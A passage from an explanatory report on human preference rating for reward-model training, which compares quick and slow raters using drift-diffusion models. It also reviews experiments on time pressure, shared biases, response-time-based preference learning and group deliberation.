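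For an item with a drift of 0.5, a rater with a threshold of 1.5 is right 82% of the time and takes 1.9 time units on average. If a deadline lowers the threshold to 0.5, accuracy drops to 62% and the mean time to about 0.25 units. The unit is arbitrary, but if it is 20 seconds, the slow rater spends an average of 38 seconds weighing the answers and the quick one 5. Lowering the threshold further moves accuracy towards 50% but never below it, because the evidence still favours the right answer on average.

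The accuracy formula is also the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2av as the gap between the two rewards. The slow rater's choices imply a gap of 1.5 points, and the quick rater's imply a gap of 0.5. In the best case for quick ratings, haste lowers every threshold by the same factor. All the gaps then shrink to a third but the answers stay in the same order, so a reward model trained on enough quick ratings could still learn which answers are better.

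### What the votes cost

Matching the slow rater takes 13 independent quick votes, whose majority is right 82% of the time. The 13 quick raters spend 3.2 time units in total, compared with 1.9 for the slow rater.

In this version of the model, a vote loses no information about the strength of the evidence, because every quick rater stops with exactly half a unit of net evidence. The waste comes from fixing the number of votes in advance. A panel of 13 keeps voting after the score has reached 7 to 0, and it stops at 7 to 6, when the evidence is thin. If the developer instead collected votes one at a time until one answer led by three, the net evidence would be three times 0.5, or 1.5 units. The slow rater requires the same amount, so accuracy would be identical. This procedure would take 7.8 votes and 1.9 time units on average, which is no more decision time than the slow rater needs.

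A vote discards information when raters must answer at a fixed moment, whatever total evidence they have accumulated. Some raters are nearly sure by then and others nearly undecided, but the vote counts them equally. Bogacz and colleagues give the accuracy at a deadline T as Φ(v√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each rater has 0.25 units of time, a single rater is right 60% of the time and a majority of 13 is right 77% of the time. Combining the 13 raters' evidence directly, if that were possible, would give 82%, the same as one rater working for all 3.25 units. A vote needs 21 raters to reach that accuracy. Developers could recover some of the loss by asking how strongly each rater prefers an answer and keeping the replies.

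Reading adds even more time. Bogacz and colleagues split a response time into the decision itself and everything else, such as perceiving the options and pressing a key. When a rater compares two long texts, most of the reading falls outside the decision, and every new rater has to repeat it. If reading takes one time unit, the slow judgment takes 2.9 units of rater time in total, the panel of 13 takes 16.2, and the panel that stops at a lead of three takes 9.7.

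### When one person's evidence runs out

So far the model overstates how well a slow rater does, because it assumes that one person can keep finding new evidence indefinitely. Someone who thinks about the origins of Berlin for an hour without looking anything up will soon run out of things to remember and start repeating the same thoughts, whereas other people will remember different things.

Bogacz and colleagues describe an extended form of the model that can represent this by letting the drift vary from one judgment to the next. Suppose two thirds of people know something that points to the right answer, which gives them a drift of 1, and one third believe something false, which gives them a drift of −1. A single person who thinks for as long as they like is right at most 67% of the time, because thinking longer only makes the misinformed surer of their mistake. A quick rater with a threshold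 of 0.5 is right 58% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent quick raters is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 94% of the time.

Here the crowd does better because it draws on many people's knowledge instead of one slow rater's. This advantage depends on the misinformed being a minority and on how the slow rater uses the time. Consulting an encyclopaedia adds evidence the rater didn't have and can turn a negative drift positive, which more pondering cannot do.

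### When every rater starts from the same place

All the quick raters so far started at zero, with no leaning either way. Suppose instead that everyone starts a quarter of a unit towards the wrong answer, perhaps from a habit of assuming that the longer answer is better. The chance of a right answer becomes

(1 − e^(−2v(a − b))) / (1 − e^(−4va)),

where b is the size of the head start, here 0.25. The table keeps the drift at 0.5 and assumes that raters err independently on the item.

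| Threshold | One rater, neutral start | Majority of 13 | One rater, start towards the wrong answer | Majority of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 35% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 96% | 61% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 82% | over 99% | 75% | 98% |

The evidence is the same in every row. With a high threshold, the head start matters little because there is time for the evidence to overcome it. Below a threshold of about 0.74, the raters are wrong more often than right, so haste has made an ordinary item misleading.

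Linn and Lawley (2024), in *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search*, analyze the extreme case, in which a person's thresholds stay fixed but the person happens to decide before a very short deadline T. In the notation used here, the chance that the person decides against the initial bias shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ab/T). The drift only multiplies this chance by a constant, so as T approaches zero the decision almost always follows the bias, however good the evidence.

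Chen and Krajbich found signs of such head starts in people. Their 102 subjects divided money between themselves and a stranger, sometimes with two seconds per choice and sometimes after a compulsory ten-second wait. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish, though the effects were modest. If pressure only added noise, everyone's choices should have moved towards 50%. A model that gave each person their own starting point reproduced the observed pattern.

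But the subjects leaned in different directions, and opposite leanings largely cancel. Suppose that, with a threshold of 0.5, half the raters in the example start a quarter of a unit towards the wrong answer and the other half start equally far towards the right one. They are then right 59% of the time on average, so a large crowd still gets the item right. A head start harms the majority vote only if most raters share it, and we can't tell from money games whether preference raters do.

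### Cues that arrive first

Hurried raters who start out neutral can also make the same error if the most visible evidence is misleading. They can see a response's length and confident tone at a glance, but to notice that a sentence wrongly claims Rome ruled Berlin, they have to read it and check it against the history they know.

Psychologists study this with conflict tasks. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver at a red light who starts to move because the light for the turning lane has gone green. In the laboratory version, the flanker task, people report the direction of a central arrow while the arrows on either side point the other way. In *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks* (Stins, Polderman and colleagues, 2008), responses faster than 400 milliseconds were wrong more often than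 right, while the misleading arrows no longer affected the accuracy of responses slower than 600 milliseconds.

The usual explanation adds a second source of drift. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* describes a steady drift from deliberate processing of the relevant feature and an automatic drift, caused by the distracting feature, that peaks early and then fades. A person who answers before the automatic drift fades follows the distracting feature.

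In a simplified version, suppose the wrong answer's tone almost immediately gives each rater half a unit of evidence in its favor, which the rater never discounts. The content supplies evidence for the right answer at the usual rate of 0.5 per unit of time. Raters who must answer after 0.25 units of time are right in 23% of cases, and a majority vote of 13 of them is right in 1%. Individual raters are right in 50% of cases after one unit of time, 77% after four, and 91% after nine.

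An early misleading cue doesn't always push accuracy below half. *Evaluating Cognitive Action Control Using Eye-Movement Analysis* used a conflict task in which people respond with their eyes, and the fastest responses to conflicting cues were still right 62% of the time, compared with 93% without a conflict. At 62% accuracy, adding raters would still help. The timescale also weakens the analogy to rating, because these effects last for a fraction of a second and even a quick rater usually has tens of seconds. The order of events might carry over, with readers registering the surface of an answer before its content, but the laboratory tasks don't show how long a reader needs to get past the surface.

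Haste may also affect judgments through what people look at first. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of people who had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject a split of money. Under pressure, people looked first at their own payoff, and those who did so more made more selfish choices. Forcing people to look at the other person's payoff first increased generosity, but only under time pressure. Unlike Chen and Krajbich, Teoh and colleagues conclude that attention explains the effects of pressure better than starting biases do. The average drop in generosity they saw under pressure did not appear in two replications.

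The disagreement affects how to design a rating task. If raters arrive with a bias, the developer has to retrain or replace them. If the bias comes from what they look at first, it might be enough to change the screen, for instance by showing the disputed factual claims before the full answers.

### Imposed speed and chosen speed

A fast rating can still be accurate, because people who set their own pace answer quickly when the evidence is clear. At a threshold of 1.5, the mean decision time is 2.25 units when the two answers are equally good (zero drift). With a drift of 2, it falls to 0.75 units, and the rater is right 99.8% of the time. If a deadline brings the average down to the same 0.75 units on the harder item, with a drift of 0.5, accuracy is only 71%. Because mean decision time is the same in both cases, the reason for a rater's speed is a better guide to accuracy than the speed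 itself.

A fast answer can reflect prejudice even when the person was free to take longer. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a large group of independent deciders with varied starting points, the first to answer are those who started closest to a decision threshold, and they give the answer they already favoured, whether or not it is correct. The last to answer choose as if they had started neutral. In one simulation of 10,000 deciders, half neutral and half biased towards the wrong answer, the first decided wrongly after about 0.01 time units and the last decided correctly after about 10. A rating platform that sent each item to many people and kept the first three replies would select for strong prior opinions. Linn and colleagues suggest weighting votes by their order, but warn that correlated evidence would change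 the results.

Comparing how long right and wrong answers take on items with known answers would help a developer tell whether a pool of raters suffers from hasty preconceptions or from a lack of knowledge. In the basic model, wrong answers to an item take as long as right ones on average. Bogacz and colleagues note that mistakes come faster than right answers if starting points vary, and slower if drifts vary. Mistakes would also come faster if everyone's starting point were biased by the same amount in the same direction, but only on items where the bias favors the wrong answer.

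### Learning from response times

If raters who are free to take their time answer faster when their preference is strong, their response times are useful training data, and rating software can record them with almost no extra effort. The strength of a strong preference is hard to measure from choices alone, because nearly everyone makes the same choice. At a threshold of 1, raters pick the favoured option 98.2% of the time when the reward gap is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3, so telling the two gaps apart takes hundreds of votes. The mean decision times, 0.48 and 0.33 units, are much easier to distinguish.

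Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build on an identity that follows from the two formulas above. Score a choice Y as +1 or −1, call the response time T, and let the drift equal the reward gap r. Then at a threshold of 1

r = (mean of Y) / (mean of T).

Using this directly is risky, since any error in estimating the mean time carries over into the reward estimate. Their method first makes rough estimates of both the reward and the mean time, then fits the final reward model with a correction term that cancels the first-order effect of errors in those estimates. For rewards that are linear in an answer's features, they prove that the error of the choices-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. Their method also had the lowest error in tests on artificial data and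 on about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the choices and response times, including those for the images, with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. They also note that in language tasks the time spent before weighing the options may depend on the text, which would make comparisons between long answers look closer than they are.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, December 2025) assumes less. It only ranks comparisons by speed within a group, such as those made by one rater, so a habitually slow person doesn't seem to have weak preferences. The reward model then learns to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that the rater settled faster. In simulations, this matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times gave no useful signal on MultiPref, a set of text comparisons from 227 crowdworkers, possibly because the recorded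 times included filling in reasons and other ratings.

Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better as a measure of strength. Using it raised the score on a separate benchmark for reward models by 3.0 percentage points. But raters also agree when they share an error.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to adapt a model to a new person without retraining. The model predicts the person's next choice from a handful of earlier choices and the time each one took. On artificial data with a type of preference absent from training, adding response times raised the accuracy of the small language model GPT-2 from 69.4% to 87.5%. On familiar types, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. The paper also reports tests on real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. For people unlike those in training,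 adding response times raised accuracy with 16 examples from 63.1% to 70.5%. This is the best evidence among the three papers that real response times help, but choosing a food involves far less reading than comparing two essays.

All three methods infer strength of preference from response speed, which is reasonable only if raters set their own pace. Commercial raters often work to an agreed time per task. However, Chen and Krajbich found that even under the two-second limit, people answered faster when their preference was stronger, so speed can still reflect strength of preference under a deadline.

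A shared head start does more damage, because it makes raters both wrong and fast. In the earlier example, the threshold is 0.5, the raters start closer to the wrong answer, and the true reward gap is 0.5 in favour of the right answer. A developer who knew the threshold but not the head start would estimate from the choices alone that the gap was 0.62 in favour of the wrong answer. Adding the response times would raise that estimate to 0.75, because the raters reached the wrong answer so quickly.

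## Experiments on people who judge quickly and slowly

In theory, haste can produce random errors, shared errors or both. Researchers can test which it produces by having many people judge the same items, some quickly and others slowly, and comparing the answers item by item.

### What would show a shared error

For each item, let q be the share of quick judges who choose option A, and s the share of slow judges who do. If haste only made some people guess at random, q would lie between s and 50%, and the majority would favor the same option in both groups. For example, if a fifth of the quick judges guessed, a slow share of 80% would become a quick share of 74%, and a slow share of 30% would become 34%. If q is further from 50% than s, or on the other side of it, haste has pushed people in a common direction. Large crowds of quick and slow judges reach different verdicts only if q and s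 lie on opposite sides of 50%.

An average over several items can hide the effect of haste on each item. If haste raises support for A from 40% to 60% on one item and lowers it from 60% to 40% on another, the average stays the same but the majority flips on both items. Haste does less harm when it shifts different people in opposite directions on the same item, because those shifts cancel in the vote.

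A change in the average is also not necessarily an error. If an item has no agreed right answer, the change shows that time affects people's answers, but calling the quick answers wrong assumes that the slow ones are better. The comparison requires many participants, because with 100 in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 percentage points between two shares near 50%. With 500, the typical gap is about 3 points.

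### Two large experiments with time limits

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on four moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless the driver diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. The fumes dilemma involves diverting poisonous fumes from a hospital room with three patients to a room with one, and the lifeboat dilemma involves throwing a dying passenger overboard to keep the boat afloat. An answer counts as utilitarian if it approves of the sacrifice.

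A random half of the subjects had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 311 students answered the same dilemmas, some after a tiring task or while memorising numbers. The distracted students gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers, but this difference was not significant either.

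The researchers also used a problem with a right answer to check that time limits affect judgment at all. People imagined drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls, hoping for a coloured one. The large bowl held 100 beans, 9% of them coloured, and the small one held 10 beans, 10% of them coloured, so the large bowl had more coloured beans but worse odds. Of those with seven seconds to answer, 33.8% chose the large bowl, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait 20 seconds before answering.

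Haste therefore nearly doubled the rate of a particular mistake. But the argument for many quick ratings still holds on this item, because about two thirds of the hurried people were right, and a majority vote of 11 of them would be right 87% of the time, compared with 82% for one slow person.

*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) reports a similar experiment on 1,501 people, with a preregistered analysis plan. Four scenarios described efficient but widely disliked practices, such as a legal market in kidneys. The hurried group accepted these practices 33% of the time and the delayed group 31%, again not a significant difference. But the same people also made six choices about dividing real money with a stranger, and time pressure made them more likely to choose equal shares when the alternative would give the stranger more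 than they got.

The table shows all 14 items from the two studies. Each money choice is between 10 units for each person and an unequal division, with the chooser's payoff listed first.

| Item and answer counted | Time limit | Compulsory delay | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: utilitarian | 66% | 59% | yes |
| Footbridge: utilitarian | 25% | 15% | yes |
| Fumes: utilitarian | 59% | 55% | no |
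| Lifeboat: utilitarian | 46% | 51% | no |
| Liver transplant for a rich man: accept | 27% | 26% | no |
| Vaccine priority for a company executive: accept | 27% | 21% | yes |
| Market in kidneys: accept | 32% | 29% | no |
| Dwarf-tossing events: accept | 46% | 47% | no |
| Equal split over 10 and 6 | 88% | 89% | no |
| Equal split over 16 and 4 | 64% | 65% | no |
| Equal split over 10 and 18 | 64% | 56% | yes |
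| Equal split over 11 and 19 | 62% | 52% | yes |
| Equal split over 12 and 4 | 70% | 77% | yes |
| Equal split over 8 and 16 | 92% | 86% | yes |

Seven items shifted significantly. On three of them (the footbridge, the vaccine and the choice against 12 and 4), the hurried answers were closer to 50%, as we would expect if haste only added guesswork. On the other four, they were further from 50%, so haste must have pushed people in a common direction. In the choice against 11 and 19, hurried people were more likely to give up one unit to stop a stranger from getting nine more. The gap between the two options would be 0.08 points in a reward model fitted to the delayed answers and 0.49 in one fitted to the hurried answers.

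Still, haste changed very few verdicts. The two groups' shares differed by 5 percentage points on average, and their majorities disagreed only on the lifeboat dilemma, where chance could explain the difference. A typical person in either group agreed with the delayed group's majority 68% of the time.

This is encouraging for quick ratings, but even the slow group judged fairly quickly. In the 2023 experiment, people under time pressure took an average of 21 seconds per scenario, and the delayed group took 49. The median AlpacaFarm rater took about 43 seconds per preference pair, so both groups in effect gave quick ratings. Neither group had any facts to look up.

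In the 2023 study, subjects rated four moral statements on a seven-point scale, and time pressure did not change the average rating. In an unplanned analysis, Persson and Tinghög found that time pressure made men slightly more accepting of repugnant practices (by 0.15 points) and women slightly less (by 0.12). These shifts nearly cancel in a mixed pool of raters but would not in a pool made up mostly of one sex.

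### Opposite results on similar dilemmas

Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 119 female Japanese students a version of the switch dilemma three times. The students first had five seconds to say whether they should pull the lever. After a questionnaire about their reasons, they answered again without a time limit. They then discussed the dilemma in groups of three or four for about five minutes and answered once more. The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%.

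A majority vote among these students would have changed sides between the first answer and the second. But 63 out of 119 is too close to half to show that hurried students in general favour pulling the lever. Everyone answered in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so the drop in support may come from answering repeatedly or from the questionnaire, which included statements such as not wanting to be responsible for harming one person.

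Students who agreed more with such statements were less likely to pull the lever, and they agreed more after the discussion. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the students became more reluctant to take responsibility rather than more attached to a moral principle, perhaps partly because they worried about how others would react. If so, the slower answers are not clearly better by Rawls's standard, which requires a judge who will not suffer for either decision.

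In both Hashimoto's study and the 2016 experiment, hurried people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found the reverse. In their first experiment, 189 American students read 20 dilemmas as text that scrolled up the screen, so that nobody could read far ahead and use the extra time to decide. Half then had unlimited time to answer, while the other half had about 4.4 seconds, then a warning and two more seconds. In five dilemmas where nobody uses physical force and the death is a side effect, 54% of answers were utilitarian without a time limit and 39% with one.

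Guessing can't explain this result. Guessing would have moved answers towards 50% from both sides, but time pressure had no effect on dilemmas that most people answered with "no", and it moved people towards "no" on evenly divided ones.

Cummins and Cummins concluded from a second experiment that a habit of saying "no" when short of time did not explain why hurried people gave fewer utilitarian answers. In it, 65 students answered within six seconds and then again with more time. Half had to say whether it was appropriate to take the action, and the other half whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to take it, which made "no" the utilitarian answer for them. If hurried people simply favoured "no", this second group should have given more utilitarian answers at first than on reflection, but they gave fewer (42% compared with 47%). With either wording, extra time made answers more utilitarian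 on the most divisive dilemmas.

A developer could easily have corrected for such a habit by reversing the question for half of the raters. A bias in the judgment itself is harder to remove, especially when its direction varies between studies. These three studies differ in country, wording and how they limited time, and none tested which difference matters. Until someone tests this, a developer can't correct hurried moral judgments by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

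### What people think about while they wait

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) varied how long people had to decide and what they thought about. Their subjects played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each person played one round with each of 20 partners. The partners were in fact computer programs, and half of them defected. After each round, the person could pay a little to reduce the partner's winnings.

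The researchers were interested in "moral punishment", which is their term for a cooperating player punishing a defector because of the defection. Some people also punish regardless of what their partner did, so the researchers separated the two with a simple model:

P(a cooperator punishes a defector) = m + (1 − m)b

Here m is the probability of moral punishment, and b is the probability of punishing anyway. The punishment rate in rounds where both players cooperated gives b, because neither has done anything to deserve punishment. The total rate can stay about the same even when m and b both change. If m fell from 0.50 to 0.44 while b rose from 0.10 to 0.20, cooperators would still punish about 55% of defectors.

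In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit lowered m and raised b. In the second, with 508 people, half had to wait 30 seconds and think carefully before deciding whether to punish. This raised m and left b unchanged. So far, time to think seems to have made punishment better targeted.

In the third experiment, all 527 people had to wait 30 seconds. Some were told to think about what punishing would cost them, and others about how fairly their partner had behaved. Those who thought about cost had a lower m and a higher b. They were also more likely to punish a cooperative partner after defecting themselves. The effects in all three experiments were small, but those in the third cannot come from differences in time, because everyone waited equally long.

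For preference raters, the guidelines serve as these instructions. A rater who spends an extra half minute considering which answer reads better may reach a different verdict than if they had spent it considering which answer is true. A developer who pays for more time without telling raters how to use it may get slower ratings with the same shared error.

### Choosing a winner and estimating a margin

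The form of a question can also lead a crowd to share an error. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had American football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, which are handicaps for the stronger team. With a ten-point spread, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than ten points.

The spreads in the study put favourites at a disadvantage, so underdogs were the better bet. The crowd still backed the favourites more often, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage. The bias grew over the season, which the researchers attribute to how people explained their wins and losses to themselves. When fans instead estimated how many points would separate the teams, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate.

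Simmons and colleagues found that a crowd can share an error that neither information nor months of practice removes. They didn't vary how long people had to decide, so their experiment does not show that haste causes the bias.

*Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) looked at speed in a similar task. Each of 248 people saw statistics for 11 of 44 past professional basketball games, with the teams' names removed. For each game, they said which team would win outright and, on a separate screen, which would win against the spread. They backed the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time, and a majority did so in 34 of the 44 games.

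In games where people were faster to name the outright winner, more of them backed the favourite against the spread. The correlation between response time and the share backing the favourite was −0.36, and it was stronger after adjusting for the size of the spread. However, Walker and colleagues measured speed but did not control it, so some other feature of those games may have made people both faster and more likely to back the favourite.

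Walker and colleagues explain this by saying that people replace a hard question with an easier one. Asked whether a team will win by more than ten points, people first think about which team will win. If that answer comes quickly and feels right, the ten-point spread has too little influence on their final choice. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Simmons and Nelson in which people who were confident about the winner backed the favourite even against spreads they had set themselves, without using the margin they had already stated.

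A rater asked which of two answers is better may make the same substitution and pick the one that looks more thorough, such as the long answer about Berlin. A developer could instead ask raters to estimate something more specific, such as the number of false statements in each answer, and compute the preference from the estimates.

The betting results make this worth trying but don't show that it would work. Margins of victory have a natural unit that fans are used to discussing, but essay quality doesn't. A rater who doesn't know that Rome never ruled Berlin will also undercount the errors.

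### The same question at three speeds

Of these studies, only *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tried to predict slow judgments from fast ones. It tested whether a model trained on a few slow judgments and many fast ones, which are easier to collect, could predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. Both tasks in the study had known answers.

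In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They could not look anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a claim by a politician or journalist was true, and they could use a search engine. The right answers were the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. In both tasks, people answered with a probability and aimed to minimise its squared distance from the truth. Someone who always answers 50% has an average squared error of 0.25.

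Each volunteer answered every question three times. In the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it and then another 180. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The volunteers gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political claims.

First answers were often near 50%, and people became more confident in one direction or the other as they spent more time. Those who were confident at the start were less likely to change their minds. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The design may have limited the gain because people were revising an answer they had already given, which can make them stick to it. They could also stop early, so some slow answers took less than 30 seconds.

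Evans and colleagues call some questions counter-intuitive because their average error was above 0.25, the error that would result if everyone answered 50%. These questions may be misleading, but a high average error doesn't prove that most people were wrong. If two people give the right answer a probability of 60% and a third is certain of the wrong one, the average error is 0.44 even though the majority is right. There were only about 2.6 people per estimation question and 1.5 per political claim, so a single confident mistake could easily raise the average above 0.25. Evans and colleagues also note that people's answers rarely went against the truth.

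### Predicting the slow answers

Evans and colleagues removed most of the slow answers from the training data to imitate a developer with a small budget for slow judgments. They then trained several models to predict unseen slow answers. They also removed 80% of the fast answers that corresponded to these test answers, so the models mostly had to work from other people's answers.

The table shows the average squared error of the predictions. "Pooled regression" combines all answers to a question and ignores who gave them. "Collaborative filtering" is a type of method used to recommend films based on similar people's ratings. The last row shows the error of a hypothetical model that knows whether each statement is true or false and predicts the average slow answer for statements of that kind.

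| Method | Estimation: all slow answers kept | 10% kept | 3% kept | Political claims: all kept | 10% kept | 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (best version) | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
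| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow answers, the best model reduced the error on estimation questions by 0.040 compared with always predicting 50%. With only 3% of the slow answers, the best model reduced it by 0.026, about two thirds as much. On political claims, the reduction fell from 0.014 to 0.010. Fast answers could therefore replace most of the slow ones with a moderate loss of accuracy, although the predictions were not very good even with all the slow answers. Pooled regression did as well as more elaborate methods, even though it used neither the text of the question nor the identity of the person.

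A prediction could be close to the slow answers and still be far from the truth, because the volunteers were often inaccurate even with several minutes and a search engine. Another baseline in the study predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with complete certainty, so its squared error equals the slow judges' own. That error was 0.216 on estimation questions and 0.242 on political claims, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but the published figures also imply that people gave the right answer an average probability of only about 67% on estimation questions and 65% on political claims.

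Evans and colleagues doubt that their data is a good testing ground. Fast and slow answers were too similar, so future work should use tasks that reward more thought and research. The typical person answered only five questions, and differences in skill among the best two thirds of participants were hard to distinguish from noise. There were also too few questions for a model to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The researchers suggest collecting far more questions, mostly with fast judgments, and asking for richer answers than a probability.

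The neural network's poor results are from 2018, and a current language model would know many of the answers. The last row of the table suggests how much that would help. Just knowing the truth lowers the error on political claims to 0.112, which is below the error of every trained model.

### From shifted answers to correlated errors

Estimating the error correlation ρ requires many items with right answers and many judges per item. The two large moral experiments had enough judges, but their items had no right answers. Evans and colleagues used questions with right answers, but too few people judged each one.

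In the moral experiments, quick answers largely preserve the order of the items. The hurried and delayed shares have a correlation of 0.95 across the four dilemmas, 0.98 across the four scenarios and 0.91 across the six money choices. These figures are rough because there are so few items, but someone who wanted to know which practices people find most acceptable after 49 seconds could have learned nearly as much from their answers after 21. The correlations would stay high even if people held a false belief they had no chance to check, because it would affect both groups equally.

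The basketball bets allow a rough estimate of ρ, because the games had results and about 60 people judged each one. In the simplest case, the same share of people, 64.4%, backs the favourite in every game. People are then wrong 35.6% of the time in the 26 games where the favourite beat the spread, and 64.4% of the time in the other 18. This gives two people's errors a correlation of 0.08, so even a huge crowd would be worth no more than about 12 independent bettors. A single person would be right 53% of the time and the majority of a huge crowd 59%. In fact, the share backing the favourite varied from game to game in a way unrelated to the results, which raises the correlation.

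Part of this correlation comes from bad luck, because an unexpected result makes everyone who trusted the statistics wrong at once, however long they thought. To measure how much haste adds to the correlation, researchers would need a second group that bets on the same games with more time.

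## What deliberation adds and what it costs

In most of the experiments described so far, people with extra time spent it thinking alone, and their answers changed little. Discussion might add more, because it lets people draw on what others know. But it also makes people's answers more alike, which is why many researchers who study crowds advise keeping people apart.

### A minute of discussion in groups of five

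*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of discussion on a live crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight factual questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had 60 seconds per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

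The main analysis covers the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. For each question, the 20 people behind four group answers spent a combined 27 minutes or so, including the time for their first answers, while all 1,400 people spent a combined total of almost eight hours on their first answers.

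An average of 1,400 answers has almost no random error left, so discussion must have reduced an error that people shared. A second try alone doesn't explain the gain, because on the questions that groups did not discuss, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

However, one group answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and two were no better than the average of ten. Members of the same group came to agree more with each other, but the groups came to differ more from one another. Deliberation can still help if it reduces the error that answers share, which averaging can't remove. For example, if first answers share an error of 20 points and scatter around it by 55, while group answers share an error of 12 and scatter by 30, one group answer typically misses by 32 points, about the same as the average of five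 first answers. The average of four group answers typically misses by 19, whereas averaging more first answers can't bring the typical miss below 20.

The groups also did better than seven formulas for combining their members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. This suggests that their advantage was not due only to a few enormous guesses distorting the crowd's plain average. In a follow-up with 100 students, the average of four group answers again beat the average of all 5,180 first answers.

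### Breaking a problem into parts

Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres high. They could average the two middle guesses and get 350, which is within 30 metres of the truth. Or they could ignore the guesses, compare the tower to a 100-storey building, and allow 3.5 metres per storey, which also gives 350. But an average can never lie outside the range of the guesses, so if everyone guesses too low, the average will be too low as well. A fresh calculation can correct that shared error.

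Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, examined whether groups combine their members' first guesses or break the problem into parts. They put 500 people into chatrooms in groups of four, with five minutes per question. The groups' answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' first answers. Ten readers then scored how far each conversation relied on one method or the other. Groups that relied more on breaking the problem into parts were more accurate, although they had not started out more accurate. The correlation between the score and the group's error was weak, at −0.20.

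In a second study, the researchers told 30 groups to break problems into parts and another 30 to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that broke problems into parts did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, cautions that 30 groups per condition is too few for a well-powered test. In a third study, the researchers taught the method to 80 people in groups and 80 people working alone. Both improved, but those in groups improved more.

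Raters could treat the Berlin pair the same way. They could list the claims in each answer, ask who knows anything about them, and then judge how much the mistakes matter, instead of asking which answer is better. It's uncertain how well this would work, because a preference label is a choice between two options, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend beyond numerical estimates. Deliberation is also expensive, since a five-minute discussion among four people takes 20 minutes of paid time, enough for about 28 quick ratings at AlpacaFarm's median pace.

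### Discussion of misleading items

*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) provides better evidence on questions with a few possible answers. It reports an experiment on 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns, who sat in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 people. The members of each group worked on one problem in silence for about five minutes, then discussed it with their neighbours for ten.

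Two of the problems were logical puzzles. In one, a sweet and a baguette cost €1.10 together and the baguette costs €1 more than the sweet, so the sweet costs 5 cents, though many people say 10. In the other, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

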